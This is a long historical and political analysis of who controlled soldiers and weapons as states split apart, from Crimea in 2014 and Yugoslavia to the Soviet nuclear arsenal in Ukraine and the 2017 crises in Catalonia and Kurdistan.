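Ambition is a doubtful motive for most officers who changed sides, even though doing so could be very good for a career. Beauregard went from US captain to Confederate brigadier general nine days after Washington accepted his resignation, and James Longstreet rose from major to the same rank within six weeks of resigning. Guo and colleagues find that Southern graduates who chose the Union ended the war with lower ranks than those who chose the Confederacy, though they were less likely to die in it. But officers could not foresee who would be promoted, and the Union was expanding its army too.

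In Crimea, Russia explicitly promised to recognise officers' ranks and pay them more. Ihor Voronchenko, then a deputy commander of the navy, said that Aksyonov had offered him the post of Crimean defence minister and that others had offered him a flat. He refused, and later commanded Ukraine's navy. Teniukh told the security council that most of the troops were local contract soldiers and that "service means money to them", in the translation of RFE/RL's *Behind Closed Doors*. Kyiv had little to offer them, and families who moved to the mainland could expect trouble finding housing. Some defectors fared badly. A Ukrainian officer quoted in UNIAN's *Fate of Crimea traitors* said that Russia gave junior officers no housing for six years and posted many to remote regions. He is not a neutral source, but other Ukrainian reports also describe transfers and dismissals.

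Officers in Crimea had reason to fear both leaving and staying. Russians and local militiamen knew where officers' families lived and threatened their wives and children. They also told officers that Ukraine would try them for abandoning their weapons if they left for the mainland. But staying was also a crime, and by March 2015 Ukraine's military prosecutors were accusing more than 5,000 servicemen of treason and desertion (UNIAN's *Prosecutors accuse thousands of servicemen in Crimea of treason, desertion*). In the American South, officers who resigned early had less to fear. HistoryNet notes that they had no guarantee against arrest for treason, but most got home.

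The timing of the Crimean defections suggests that people waited to see who would win. For almost three weeks the Russians pressed commanders to defect, with little success. After the annexation, most of the garrison accepted their terms. But the annexation also forced soldiers to choose between Ukrainian service and staying at home, when until then they had been able to do both. The timing alone therefore can't show whether they were backing the likely winner or were attached to their homes. Expected victory explains much less in 1861, because the Union had far more people and industry, and the officers who left it in April were joining the weaker side.

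Whether resistance in Crimea was hopeless depends on the date. In late February, according to Kofman and colleagues, the Ukrainians had 41 tanks and much more firepower than the Russian fleet's single infantry brigade. Skrukwa, however, counts only about 3,000 Ukrainians in ground units able to fight, and says some of their equipment was out of order. By early March Russia had brought in reinforcements, and Kyiv was more worried about an invasion of the mainland.

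### Would clearer orders have helped?

On 28 February, Turchynov ordered troops to use weapons if anyone stormed their bases. For nearly three weeks, nobody did so in a way that the guard-duty regulations had foreseen. Nikiforov described a lorry outside the Kerch base with 15 or 20 Russian soldiers in it. No one had attacked a sentry or declared war, and he asked who would have given the order to open fire on it.

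Storozhenko admitted that Turchynov had told him by telephone to use weapons. He argued that a phone call was not an official order, and that the written version was an attempt to make local commanders responsible for any bloodshed. The Ukrainian journalist Yuriy Butusov replied that military regulations allow superiors to give orders orally and by telephone. Butusov was right about the rules, and Storozhenko's decision to join the Russian army gives reason to doubt that his legal objections were sincere. But his complaint about responsibility has some merit. Kyiv had decided that the garrisons should hold out as long as they could without starting a fight, and it left each commander to judge when holding out had become fighting.

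Loyal officers resented this as well. The Independent's *Crimea crisis* reported that besieged troops felt let down because no orders came. When Nikiforov told Teniukh on live television on 21 March that things were far from under control, the minister told him not to cry. Some orders never arrived because the Russians had intercepted them or cut communications. Polityuk and Zverev report that an isolated commander at one border guard base arranged his own surrender with a Russian officer. Pro-Russian civilians would force the gate, and the Russian troops would walk in behind them because his men would be unable to shoot civilians. About half the unit then joined Russia. The commander refused, and the Russians let him leave.

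Better orders would probably have saved equipment. On 3 March crews of the naval aviation brigade flew their planes and helicopters to the mainland, apparently on their officers' own initiative. They left before the siege closed, as Anderson and Slemmer had done in 1860–61. If Kyiv had ordered other units to move in the last days of February, some ships might have escaped too, though Berezovsky's cancelled order shows that much depended on the man responsible for passing an order on.

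It is less likely that clear orders would have changed many loyalties. The SBU plainly told its Crimean staff to report to Kyiv, but a large share of them never came. Military prosecutors opened a case against 1,372 of them, according to UNIAN's *Over 1,300 SBU officers desert in 2014*. They knew without legal advice which government had the authority to summon them, but most had homes in Crimea that they would have had to leave if they obeyed.

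Latvia, which also has a large Russian-speaking population, has since changed its law so that unit commanders must resist an attack by default, without waiting for instructions. That removes the excuse Storozhenko gave. Such an order works only if officers are willing to follow it, and Latvia's security services had already begun in 2008 to vet everyone who joins the armed forces, from private to general.

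## Who controlled the weapons when Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union broke up?

Russian troops had surrounded the Ukrainian forces' weapons in Crimea before most Ukrainian officers there chose a side. In Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union, the struggle over weapons began well before the break-up. The Yugoslav federal army tried to disarm the republics in 1990, a year before any of them declared independence. Soviet commanders began withdrawing nuclear warheads from the republics with more unrest in 1989, but thousands of warheads were still in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan when those countries became independent.

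Custody of a weapon is physical possession of it. Operational control is the ability to make it work, through codes, credentials or trained staff. Anyone who picks up a loaded rifle has both, but a state can have custody of a nuclear missile without operational control, as Ukraine did for more than two years.

### Yugoslavia's two forces

Yugoslavia's federal army, the Yugoslav People's Army (JNA), drew conscripts from all six republics and had nearly all the tanks, aircraft and ships. The Territorial Defence was a reserve force that each republic organised and paid for. Yugoslavia set it up after the Warsaw Pact invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, so that local people could keep fighting if an invader defeated the regular army. Its weapons, mostly infantry arms, were therefore spread across the country in hundreds of local stores. The force also gave every republic the beginnings of an army.

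In the spring of 1990, parties that wanted looser ties with Belgrade won elections in Slovenia and Croatia. In mid-May, as power was changing hands, the JNA's general staff ordered the Territorial Defence to move its weapons into army depots. Slovenia's Territorial Defence commander, General Ivan Hočevar, passed the order down to his districts. Some local officials balked and alerted Ljubljana, and on 19 May Slovenia's presidency told them to stop handing weapons over. By then the army had most of them. Most estimates are that Slovenia kept between 30 and 40 percent. Croatia's new leaders reacted too late and kept almost none.

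### Slovenia's second chain of command

Slovenia's defence minister, Janez Janša, and its interior minister, Igor Bavčar, could not rely on Hočevar, so they secretly built another command. They used an institution called National Protection, which guarded factories and neighbourhoods and answered to the republic's authorities. The JNA had paid it little attention. Trusted police and Territorial Defence officers recruited about 20,000 men within a few months and arranged access to the weapons the army had missed.

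In late September 1990, the Slovenian parliament amended the republic's constitution to take command of the Territorial Defence in peacetime, and Slovenia replaced Hočevar. JNA troops occupied the force's headquarters in Ljubljana a few days later, but the new commanders were working elsewhere. The secret organisation then merged into the Territorial Defence. By the following spring, Slovenia was training its own conscripts instead of sending them to the JNA.

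Slovenia declared independence on 25 June 1991 and took over the border posts, which collected customs duties for the federation. On 27 June the JNA sent about 2,000 soldiers, with federal police and customs officers, to retake the posts. Its commanders seem to have expected a show of force to be enough. But Territorial Defence units blocked the roads and surrounded JNA barracks, and the Slovenian authorities cut off the barracks' electricity, water and telephones.

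During the Ten-Day War, the JNA had about 22,300 personnel in Slovenia, against 35,200 territorial soldiers and 10,000 police. It lost 45 dead and 4,693 captured, many of them conscripts who surrendered with little or no fighting. Slovenia lost 19 dead. An agreement on 7 July suspended Slovenia's declaration of independence for three months, and within two weeks the federal presidency decided to withdraw the JNA from Slovenia.

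The rifles that Slovenia kept in 1990 made this resistance possible, but they only partly explain the result. The JNA could have used far more force. Serbia's leaders had little interest in holding a republic where few Serbs lived. The army's top command was also in disarray. Its commander-in-chief, Yugoslavia's eight-member presidency, had been without a chairman since mid-May because Serbia and its allies were blocking the Croatian candidate, Stjepan Mesić. The generals relied instead on a decision by the federal government, whose prime minister later disputed how much force he had authorised.

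### The sieges in Croatia

Croatia had to build its forces from the police and whatever weapons it could buy abroad. Its defence minister, Martin Špegelj, a former JNA general, wanted to surround JNA barracks while the army was fighting in Slovenia. President Franjo Tuđman refused, fearing all-out war, and Špegelj soon left his post. By September Croatia was at war anyway. Mesić, who had finally become federal president in July, ordered the JNA back to barracks on 11 September, but its commanders ignored him. Three days later Croatia cut off supplies and power to JNA bases across the republic.

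What happened next depended heavily on each garrison's commander:

- **Varaždin:** General Vladimir Trifunović surrendered after eight days, with about 1,000 soldiers and more than 70 tanks. Two of his men had died. A Croatian court later convicted him in his absence of war crimes, and a Yugoslav court convicted him for surrendering.
- **Bjelovar:** Major Milan Tepić blew up an ammunition depot to keep it from the Croatians, killing himself and 11 of them. The main garrison surrendered the same day.
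- **Logorište:** the garrison of 685 broke out in November with part of its equipment.

By the time the sieges ended on 23 November 1991, Croatia had captured about 250 tanks, at least 400 artillery pieces and 180,000 small arms. In September, the JNA had about 1,100 tanks for its entire Croatian campaign. Croatia now had a much heavier arsenal than the one it had lost in 1990, but it also lost control of about a third of its territory in 1991. It is hard to say how much of that territorial loss an armed Territorial Defence would have prevented.

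The JNA was also running short of soldiers. About 3,000 of its officers defected to Croatia. When it called up reservists in Serbia in the autumn of 1991, only about half reported, and the usual estimate for Belgrade is 15 percent. By then the army held plenty of tanks but had too few infantry to support them, and it had to scale back its offensive.

### What the Soviet republics inherited

The Soviet military had built its nuclear forces as a single system, with underground cables running to Moscow (Budjeryn 2022, *Proliferation and Succession*), so it could not simply divide them among the republics. In December 1991 the republics therefore agreed to keep the system whole under the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), the loose association that replaced the Soviet Union.

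Strategic warheads are the long-range ones, carried by intercontinental missiles and heavy bombers. Tactical warheads are for the battlefield and include artillery shells, mines and torpedoes. Budjeryn's doctoral dissertation gives these figures for 1991:

| Republic | Missiles and bombers | Strategic warheads | Tactical warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 176 missiles, 44 bombers | at least 1,828 | 2,633 |
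| Kazakhstan | 104 missiles, 40 bombers | 1,410 | none |
| Belarus | 54 missiles, later 81 | 54, later 81 | more than 1,000 |

Published totals vary. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI lists 1,568 strategic warheads in Ukraine under the rules of START, the US-Soviet arms treaty of July 1991, under which each bomber was counted as carrying fewer weapons than it could. SIPRI also thought that all 15 Soviet republics, including Kazakhstan, had probably held tactical weapons. By any count, Ukraine had more warheads on its soil than Britain, France and China combined.

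The tactical nuclear weapons caused the most immediate alarm because they were small and widely scattered. In early 1990, rioters in Azerbaijan reportedly came close to seizing a nuclear weapons depot outside Baku.

### Who could launch a missile from Ukraine?

Launch authority belonged to whoever held the "nuclear briefcases", three portable terminals for authorising a strike. The plotters of the August 1991 coup in Moscow reportedly took Soviet president Mikhail Gorbachev's briefcase. The commander of the rocket forces reportedly lowered the missiles' alert level to stop them from using the briefcase. Gorbachev got it back, and when he resigned on 25 December he handed it to Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin.

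Under the CIS agreements, Yeltsin could order a launch only with the approval of the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Moscow connected the four leaders by a special telephone line. Yeltsin had already told the US secretary of state, James Baker, that the other three did not understand how these things worked and would be "satisfied with having telephones". He later reportedly signed a decree allowing Russia to skip the consultation in an emergency, an exception that would probably cover almost any nuclear launch.

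Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, wanted a real veto over launches from Ukrainian soil, and in April 1992 he asked specialists about a "blocking button" that would physically stop them. The head of Khartron, the Ukrainian firm that designed missile guidance systems, told him that engineers could not build such a button into the system without Russia's consent.

Kravchuk settled for an arrangement with General Volodymyr Mikhtyuk, who commanded the 43rd Rocket Army in Ukraine. The two men shared a spoken code, and Mikhtyuk was not to carry out a launch order from Moscow without it. This gave Kravchuk a procedural veto but no way to launch anything himself. The veto would work only if Mikhtyuk kept his word, and nobody ever tested it.

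Ukraine had custody of the main warhead stores on its territory, according to *The Disintegration of the USSR and the Fate of the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025). Historians had believed for years that Moscow controlled these as well. Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who worked on the negotiations, recalled Ukrainian officials telling him in 1993 that their own personnel ran the stores. Retired Russian officers later confirmed this to him, saying they had trusted the Ukrainians because they had served together. Budjeryn, who had written that Moscow controlled the central stores, accepted the correction after reading the memoir of a former missile division commander, who said the stores became part of Ukraine's armed forces in 1992.

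### Locks, oaths and spare parts

The warheads also had electronic locks that prevented anyone without the right code from arming them, and other devices guarded against attempts to bypass the locks. But some of the tactical weapons may not have had locks. The Russian general in charge of warheads from 1992 wrote that Russia's forces were not fully equipped with locks until 1993, and Polina Sinovets, a Ukrainian specialist, infers that many of the weapons in Ukraine probably lacked them. If she is right, a field commander might have been able to use one of these weapons, which would explain why Moscow hurried to remove them.

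In January 1992 the CIS adopted an oath for its strategic forces that required servicemen to be loyal to both their country of citizenship and the country where they were stationed, so a Russian citizen at a Ukrainian missile base would have sworn loyalty to both governments. Ukraine wanted its own oath instead. On 13 February, six bombers flew from a Ukrainian airbase to Russia and did not return.

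Sources disagree about when the missile officers swore loyalty to Ukraine. Ukrainian officials told Pifer that all of them had done so in 1992. Budjeryn found that the strategic bomber crews and many missile units had taken the oath by mid-1992. But SIPRI cites a contemporary report that the commander of the 43rd Rocket Army did not take it until 21 January 1994. If that is correct, Kravchuk's veto depended for two years on a general who had not sworn loyalty to Ukraine.

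Ukraine and Russia partly depended on each other for maintenance. Ukraine had no plant for making or servicing warheads, but its Pivdenmash factory in Dnipropetrovsk had built many of Russia's missiles and still serviced them. In 1992 Stanislav Konyukhov, chief designer at the separate Pivdenne missile design bureau, suggested trading that work for Russian maintenance of the warheads in Ukraine. But Time magazine reported that Ukraine was refusing to let Russian engineers do routine maintenance, and that Russian officers feared the missiles were deteriorating.

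### Could Ukraine have taken full control?

Optimistic estimates were that Ukraine would need months to gain operational control of the weapons. Blair (1993), in *Ukraine's Nuclear Backlash*, judged that if Ukraine seized the missiles intact, it might get around the Russian locks quickly. It would then mainly have to program new targets, and the whole job might take several months. Senior Russian officers told *Time* that Ukraine was working on the codes, especially those for the bombers' weapons, and would need six months to a year. The officers had a motive to exaggerate, because Russia wanted the United States to pressure Ukraine.

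Blair's estimate assumed that Russia would not interfere while Ukraine worked, which seems very optimistic, and he warned that Russia might use force. In early 1992, when Ukraine stopped returning mere tactical weapons, Russian officials threatened that the weapons "may be destroyed at their current locations".

SIPRI doubted that Ukraine could have retargeted the missiles at all, because Ukraine lacked the satellite mapping data. Neither of its two main missile types was well suited to deterring Russia. Ukraine had built the SS-24 and could maintain it, but its locks were Russian and it could not hit anything closer than about 2,000 kilometres, which ruled out Moscow. The SS-19 could hit nearer targets and had largely Ukrainian-made locks, but Russia had built it and it ran on toxic liquid fuel that Ukraine could not handle properly. The bombers' cruise missiles had simpler locks, but their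 target and guidance data had already been removed.

Keeping an arsenal for decades would have been even harder. Warheads age, and Ukraine could neither enrich uranium nor extract plutonium to make new ones. According to Budjeryn, its plans for an enrichment plant never got past a feasibility study. The Belfer Center still judges that Ukraine had the science and industry to fill such gaps in a relatively short time. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes Ukraine's expertise as a bigger proliferation opportunity than the missiles.

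Ukraine could therefore probably have made some of the weapons usable within a year or two if Russia had not intervened, and could perhaps have built its own arsenal later. The period before the first weapon was usable would have been the most dangerous, because Ukraine would have shown its intentions before it could act on them.

### From Lisbon to Budapest

In December 1991 Ukraine agreed to send its tactical warheads to Russia by 1 July 1992 and to be free of nuclear weapons by the end of 1994. The United States had made clear that recognition depended on a satisfactory nuclear settlement, and it recognised the new states on 25 December.

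Kravchuk halted the tactical transfers in late February 1992, saying he had no guarantee that Russia was destroying the warheads. On 10 April he and Yeltsin agreed on a procedure for checking this, and Russia had all the tactical weapons by early May. Sinovets says Ukraine's defence ministry, which was still heavily under Russian influence, restarted the shipments without its civilian leaders' consent. Kyiv became more careful about the strategic weapons after that.

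The nuclear missiles on its territory gave Ukraine bargaining power, even though it could not launch them. START required inspectors to visit missile silos, and Ukraine could refuse to let them in. The United States had wanted to keep the treaty between itself and Russia, but Ukraine's ability to block inspections made that impractical.

The Lisbon Protocol of 23 May 1992 made Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan parties to START, alongside Russia, as successors of the Soviet Union. In return, the three states promised to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as states without nuclear weapons "in the shortest possible time". The NPT recognises only five nuclear powers and bars its other members from having nuclear weapons. In separate letters, the three heads of state also promised to remove all nuclear weapons within START's seven-year timetable.

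Kazakhstan ratified START in July 1992 and Belarus in February 1993, and both had joined the NPT by February 1994. Ukraine's parliament did not ratify START until November 1993, and it attached 13 conditions. Under one of them, Ukraine would give up only 42 percent of its warheads. The parliament also rejected the promise to join the NPT quickly. The United States and Russia refused to accept this as ratification.

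The United States had joined the Russian-Ukrainian talks that autumn, and on 14 January 1994 the three presidents signed the Trilateral Statement in Moscow. It set out an exchange:

- **Ukraine** would send all its strategic warheads to Russia for dismantling. At least 200 had to go within ten months, and Ukraine also had to remove the warheads from all its SS-24s in that time.
- **Russia** would pay for the uranium in the warheads with fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations. The deal was worth an estimated $1 billion.
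- **The United States** would pay to eliminate the missiles, silos and bombers in Ukraine, and would help to finance the Russian fuel.

Ukraine insisted on receiving the fuel at the same pace as it gave up the warheads, so neither side had to trust the other very much. By the autumn of 1994, Ukraine had sent 360 warheads to Russia and received 100 tonnes of fuel in return.

In November 1994, Ukraine's parliament voted 301 to 8 to join the NPT. On 5 December, at a summit in Budapest, Ukraine formally joined the treaty, and the leaders of Ukraine, Russia, Britain and the United States signed the Budapest Memorandum. Belarus and Kazakhstan received similar documents.

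In the memorandum, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, and not to use force or economic coercion against it. They also promised not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine unless it attacked them in alliance with a nuclear power. If someone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, the three countries would seek immediate action by the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. If questions arose about these commitments, the signatories would consult.

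The memorandum did not commit anyone to defend Ukraine. The Americans had insisted on the word "assurances" in the English text because "guarantees" would have suggested a military commitment like NATO's. According to SIPRI, the assurances added nothing to what the NPT's nuclear powers and European security agreements already offered. The memorandum also did not specify what would happen if a signatory violated it.

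The last strategic warheads left Ukraine by June 1996. By the end of 2001, Ukraine had eliminated the missiles, silos and bombers, except for some that it gave Russia in exchange for debt relief. The deal traded warheads for fuel in instalments that each side could count, but no similar mechanism backed the promise about borders.

### Should Ukraine have kept the weapons?

Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022, breaking its Budapest promises both times. Many Ukrainians now think their country gave up the weapons for nothing. NTI's *Risky Business* describes two opposing views. One is that Vladimir Putin would never have dared to invade a nuclear-armed Ukraine, and the other is that the weapons were never Ukraine's to give up.

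The second view is weaker than it sounds. Ukraine had helped build the Soviet arsenal and had as good a claim as Russia to be a Soviet successor state. In the Lisbon Protocol, the United States and Russia accepted it as one for the purposes of START. Ukrainian leaders used this claim of ownership mainly to demand compensation, security promises and equal treatment. Sinovets and Budjeryn studied the Ukrainian debates of 1990–94 and found that "deterrence thinking was conspicuously lacking".

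Yuri Kostenko, a minister who led the pro-nuclear group in parliament, argued that even nuclear weapons Ukraine could not fire made its territory safer, at a time when Russian politicians were already laying claim to Crimea. His argument depends on Russia having been unsure whether Ukraine could launch the weapons, but Moscow had designed the control system and knew its limits. The Cato Institute concludes that without command and control, the arsenal could not have been a deterrent.

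Pifer's case against keeping the weapons is mostly about the 1990s. Ukraine would have lost American and European aid, support for International Monetary Fund loans, and its partnership with NATO, and would have had to spend heavily on a nuclear industry, all while its economy was collapsing. Budjeryn adds that a Ukraine that had refused to join the NPT "would not be the same country it is today but with nuclear weapons". The Lugar Center's *The Role of Nuclear Weapons During the Crisis in Ukraine* goes further, arguing that "far worse things would have happened long before 2014".

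Nuclear weapons probably would not have saved Crimea. In February 2014 Ukraine's security council would not even declare martial law, so its members seem unlikely to have threatened Moscow with nuclear weapons over a parliament building seized by unmarked troops. The argument for a Ukrainian deterrent is much stronger for 2022, when Russian columns were advancing on Kyiv and the state's survival was at stake. Russia's own arsenal certainly affected the war that year, since, as Sinovets points out, fear of nuclear escalation helped to keep American troops out.

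Ukrainian leaders have since cited the memorandum as a grievance and as an argument for joining NATO. On 19 February 2022, five days before the invasion, President Volodymyr Zelensky called for consultations under it and said that if they failed, Ukraine would have every right to doubt the decisions of 1994. In October 2024 he said that Ukraine's choice was between nuclear weapons and an alliance such as NATO, then quickly added that it was not building a bomb. Bill Clinton, who signed the memorandum for the United States, said in 2023 that he felt terrible about having persuaded Ukraine to disarm.

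American opinion remains divided too. A few weeks into the invasion, Common Dreams (2022) published a defence of disarmament, which said that after the Chernobyl disaster many Ukrainians had seen the weapons as "an expensive headache". The Washington Times (2023) reported that some observers now thought Ukraine had made a mistake, but added that Ukraine had never had independent command of the weapons. Budjeryn still argues against a Ukrainian bomb, but admits that persuading Ukrainians "has just gotten much, much harder".

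The more convincing criticism is that Ukraine accepted too weak a promise in return. It had the most bargaining power before it shipped the warheads to Russia, and by mid-1996 it had none left to withhold. But Ukraine may not have been able to get a stronger promise. The American negotiators had ruled out a defence commitment, and Ukraine badly needed fuel and money. Pifer says neither American nor Ukrainian officials foresaw what Russia would do in 2014 and 2022. He thinks disarmament might have turned out very differently if Kyiv had seriously expected an invasion.

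## How did Madrid and Baghdad regain control in 2017?

In October 2017, Spain and Iraq each moved against a region that had just held an independence vote without the central government's consent. Spain dismissed the Catalan government and had its own ministers run the region's departments for seven months. Iraq stopped international flights to the Kurdistan Region, sent troops into the oil city of Kirkuk and later cut the region's share of the federal budget, but it left the Kurdish government in office.

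### The warning to Catalonia

Under Article 155 of Spain's constitution, the national government can act against a region that breaks its legal obligations or seriously harms the general interest. It must first formally warn the region's president. If the president doesn't comply, it can take "the necessary measures" with the approval of an absolute majority of the Senate. The constitution doesn't list those measures. According to the Ministerio de la Presidencia's *Orden PRA/1034/2017, de 27 de octubre* (2017), which contains the cabinet's proposal to the Senate, Spain had invoked the article only once before, in 1989, against a region that was not meeting its tax obligations, and the warning alone was enough then.

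On 10 October 2017, Carles Puigdemont told the Catalan parliament that the referendum had given Catalonia the right to become independent, then asked it to suspend the effects so that talks could begin. This left unclear whether he had declared independence. The next day, Mariano Rajoy's Spanish cabinet told him to answer yes or no by 10 a.m. on 16 October, and said it would treat any other reply as a yes. If he had declared independence, he had until 10 a.m. on 19 October to revoke the declaration. Puigdemont sent two letters that neither answered the question nor revoked a declaration, and on 21 October the cabinet asked the Senate to approve direct rule. On 26 October he nearly called a regional election himself, which might have averted direct rule, but he backed out.

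The Senate voted 214 to 47 in favour on 27 October, within an hour of the Catalan parliament's declaration of independence. Its resolution left out two powers that Rajoy's cabinet had requested (Senado, 2017). One was over Catalonia's public broadcaster. The other, which the senators considered unconstitutional, would have given a government appointee 30 days to block bills in the Catalan parliament.

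### What did Madrid take over?

That evening the cabinet issued five decrees, listed in La Moncloa's *Consejo de Ministros extraordinario* (2017). They dismissed Puigdemont, then his vice-president and ministers, assigned their powers to national authorities, removed a first group of senior officials, and dissolved the Catalan parliament and called an election. Rajoy set the vote for 21 December, although the Senate had given him six months to call one.

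The Catalan administration itself stayed in place, and each department now answered to the matching ministry in Madrid. The new superiors had wide powers:

- **Departments:** their orders bound all regional staff, including those of public companies. They could require prior approval for any decision, and a decision without it was void.
- **Police:** they could give the Mossos direct orders and, if necessary, replace them with national police.
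- **Finances:** they could control the region's income and spending to keep money from going to the independence plan.
- **Computing:** they took over the region's telecommunications and IT functions, including its information security centre and the centre that ran the administration's computer systems. The Civil Guard had entered the latter on the eve of the referendum, on a court's order, to shut down voting software.

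Madrid dismissed 259 people, abolished 24 public bodies and took over four more, according to ServidorsCAT, an association of Catalan public workers (Catalan News' *259 public servants fired by Spain using direct rule*). The association opposed direct rule and had no reason to undercount, but 259 is still a tiny share of a workforce of roughly 200,000. The dismissals were concentrated among senior posts and included all the Catalan ministers. Ministerio de la Presidencia's *Real Decreto 954/2017, de 31 de octubre* (2017) dismissed further senior officials four days after the first group.

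### Why did so few Catalan officials resist?

On Monday 30 October, most Catalan civil servants went to work. One dismissed minister, Josep Rull, posted a photograph of himself at his desk but left soon afterwards. Puigdemont was on his way to Brussels. The Mossos accepted Ferran López, Trapero's deputy, as their new chief. Roads and railway lines were blocked during a strike on 8 November, mostly by protesters, but the departments kept working.

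The simplest explanation is that officials received orders from only one government. After the declaration, Puigdemont's cabinet issued no decrees for the new republic and didn't even lower the Spanish flag over its headquarters. In a recorded message on 28 October, he called for "democratic opposition" to Article 155 but gave civil servants no instructions, so any who wanted to obey the republic would have had to guess how.

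Disobedience was also risky for officials because the measures treated it as a breach of the duty of loyalty to the constitution, which could lead to disciplinary proceedings and a referral to prosecutors. Officials who complied were protected, since any attempt by the Catalan administration to punish them for obeying the courts or direct rule was void. In early November, a judge sent eight of the dismissed ministers to prison to await trial. The Spanish finance ministry had also controlled most of the region's payments since September, so Madrid already had some control over salaries.

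The early election also contributed to the calm. It gave independence supporters a chance to win back the regional government within eight weeks, and their parties decided to stand, even though this meant accepting an election that Rajoy had called. It is hard to say how much each of these reasons contributed, but fear of punishment alone can't explain the calm. The threat of prosecution had not stopped thousands of people from organising the vote on 1 October, when the organisers had given them something definite to do.

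### The election and the court's verdict

Parties that favoured independence won 70 of the 135 seats on 21 December, with about 47.5 percent of the vote. Direct rule was to last until a new Catalan government took office, but forming one took five months because the leading candidates were abroad or in prison. In May 2018 the parliament elected Quim Torra as president. He tried to appoint as ministers two people in prison and two in Belgium. Madrid, which still controlled the region's official gazette, refused to publish the appointments. Torra chose other people, and direct rule ended at the start of June.

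The Constitutional Court ruled on the measures in July 2019, more than a year after they had ended. More than 50 members of the Spanish parliament from the left-wing Unidos Podemos group had brought the main case, which the court decided in judgment 89/2019 (Tribunal Constitucional). They and others argued that Puigdemont's ambiguous letters were not a refusal and that the warning should have specified what measures would follow. The judges rejected both arguments. They struck down only a rule that denied legal force to texts published in the Catalan gazettes without Madrid's approval. According to the journal article *Las medidas y la aplicación del artículo 155 CE a Cataluña* (2020), the court found the measures "almost fully" constitutional.

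The judges did limit future use of Article 155. Ridao (2019), in *El 155 según el TC*, stresses that they treated it as an exceptional and temporary last resort. A government could not use it to suspend a region's autonomy indefinitely, let alone abolish the region's institutions. But officials who doubted the legality of Madrid's orders in 2017 had to act without this ruling.

### The Kurdish referendum

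Iraq's Kurds have governed themselves since 1991, and the 2005 constitution recognises their region and its government, the Kurdistan Regional Government (KRG). Kurds, Arabs, Turkmen, Yazidis and others live in a band of disputed territory outside the region's boundaries. Article 140 of the constitution required a census in these areas, then a referendum on joining the region, by the end of 2007, but neither took place, according to *Thousands protest in Irbil as Baghdad moves to seize Kurdish oil* (Martany and Abdul-Zahra, 2026). When the Iraqi army collapsed under an Islamic State offensive in 2014, the Peshmerga, the Kurdish armed forces, took control of Kirkuk.

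Masoud Barzani, president of the Kurdistan Region, called an independence referendum for 25 September 2017 and included the disputed areas. The Kurdish electoral commission reported that 92.7 percent voted for independence, on a turnout of about 72 percent. Barzani described the result as a mandate to negotiate with Baghdad. The region never unilaterally declared independence, so Baghdad was responding to the vote and to the prospect of losing Kirkuk permanently.

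The referendum result is weak evidence of what people in the disputed areas wanted. Kirkuk's provincial council had agreed to take part in the vote at a session that most of its Arab and Turkmen members boycotted, and many Arab and Turkmen voters stayed at home. The UN mission in Iraq refused any role, and the Peshmerga were in charge of security. Iraq's parliament had voted to dismiss Kirkuk's Kurdish governor, Najmaddin Karim, and the Federal Supreme Court had ordered a halt to the referendum. Karim stayed in his post and the vote went ahead because neither the parliament nor the court had effective control in Kirkuk.

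### From the flight ban to Kirkuk

The day after the referendum, Prime Minister Haider al-Abadi gave the KRG three days to hand over its airports. It refused, and from 6 p.m. on 29 September Baghdad stopped international flights to Erbil and Sulaymaniyah. Domestic flights continued, so people could still go abroad through Baghdad. Al-Abadi could do this without sending anyone to Erbil because foreign airlines accepted Baghdad's authority over Iraqi airspace.

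Baghdad also demanded control of the border posts with Turkey and Iran. For this it depended on both countries, which had Kurdish minorities and opposed the referendum. Both held military exercises with Iraqi troops near the crossings. But the KRG's customs officers kept working there, and the KRG kept most of the border revenue.

In mid-October, Iraqi forces massed south of Kirkuk and told the Peshmerga to leave the military base, the airport and the oilfields. The army, the counter-terrorism service, the federal police and militias that were mainly Shia advanced on the night of 15 October. By the next afternoon they were in the governor's office. Karim fled to Erbil, and his Arab deputy, Rakan al-Jabouri, took over as acting governor. Over the following days the Peshmerga also left Sinjar, Makhmour, Khanaqin and most of the other disputed land they had gained since 2014.

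### Two parties, two armies

Kirkuk fell so quickly largely because the Peshmerga were divided. Most units belonged to either Barzani's Kurdistan Democratic Party (KDP) or the Patriotic Union of Kurdistan (PUK), which had fought each other in a civil war in the 1990s. *From civil war to political deadlock* (Karim and Aldroubi, 2026) traces their rivalry back decades. PUK units held most of the front around Kirkuk. The PUK's founder, Jalal Talabani, had died on 3 October, and its leaders disagreed about the referendum and how far to resist Baghdad.

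When Iraqi forces advanced on Kirkuk, many PUK commanders ordered their men to withdraw. Others, loyal to the veteran PUK leader Kosrat Rasul, stayed and fought. The KDP accused part of the Talabani family of betraying Kirkuk in a deal with Baghdad and Iran. The Iranian general Qassem Soleimani had visited PUK leaders just before the attack. Jalal Talabani's son Bafel defended the withdrawal as a way to avoid a battle the Kurds would lose. Both accounts may be partly true, since PUK leaders would have had good reason to make a deal if they expected to lose.

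The Kurdish split only partly explains Baghdad's success, since KDP units also gave up Sinjar and other areas with little fighting. They resisted harder later in October, near Zummar and Altun Kupri, when Iraqi troops approached the region's own boundaries. The Iraqis had American tanks and recent experience against Islamic State, and Washington, which armed both sides, declined to intervene. A united Peshmerga could probably have made Kirkuk much harder to take, but it is doubtful that they could have kept it.

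The Peshmerga rank and file had a different problem from the Catalan police. Few doubted that Baghdad was their opponent, but whether they were ordered to fight or retreat depended on which party, and which leader within it, had recruited them.

### Oil, salaries and the budget

The KRG lost the Bai Hassan and Avana oilfields near Kirkuk on 17 October, and with them roughly half of its oil exports. Baghdad gained the fields but could not export much from them for a year, because the only working pipeline to Turkey ran through the Kurdistan Region. Kirkuk's exports through that pipeline resumed in November 2018, after the two governments reached an agreement.

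The loss of exports hurt the region so much because Baghdad had suspended its budget transfers in 2014 in a dispute over independent oil sales. The KRG had already been paying teachers, doctors and Peshmerga late and only in part. In December 2017 protesters in Sulaymaniyah province attacked party offices over unpaid salaries, and several people died.

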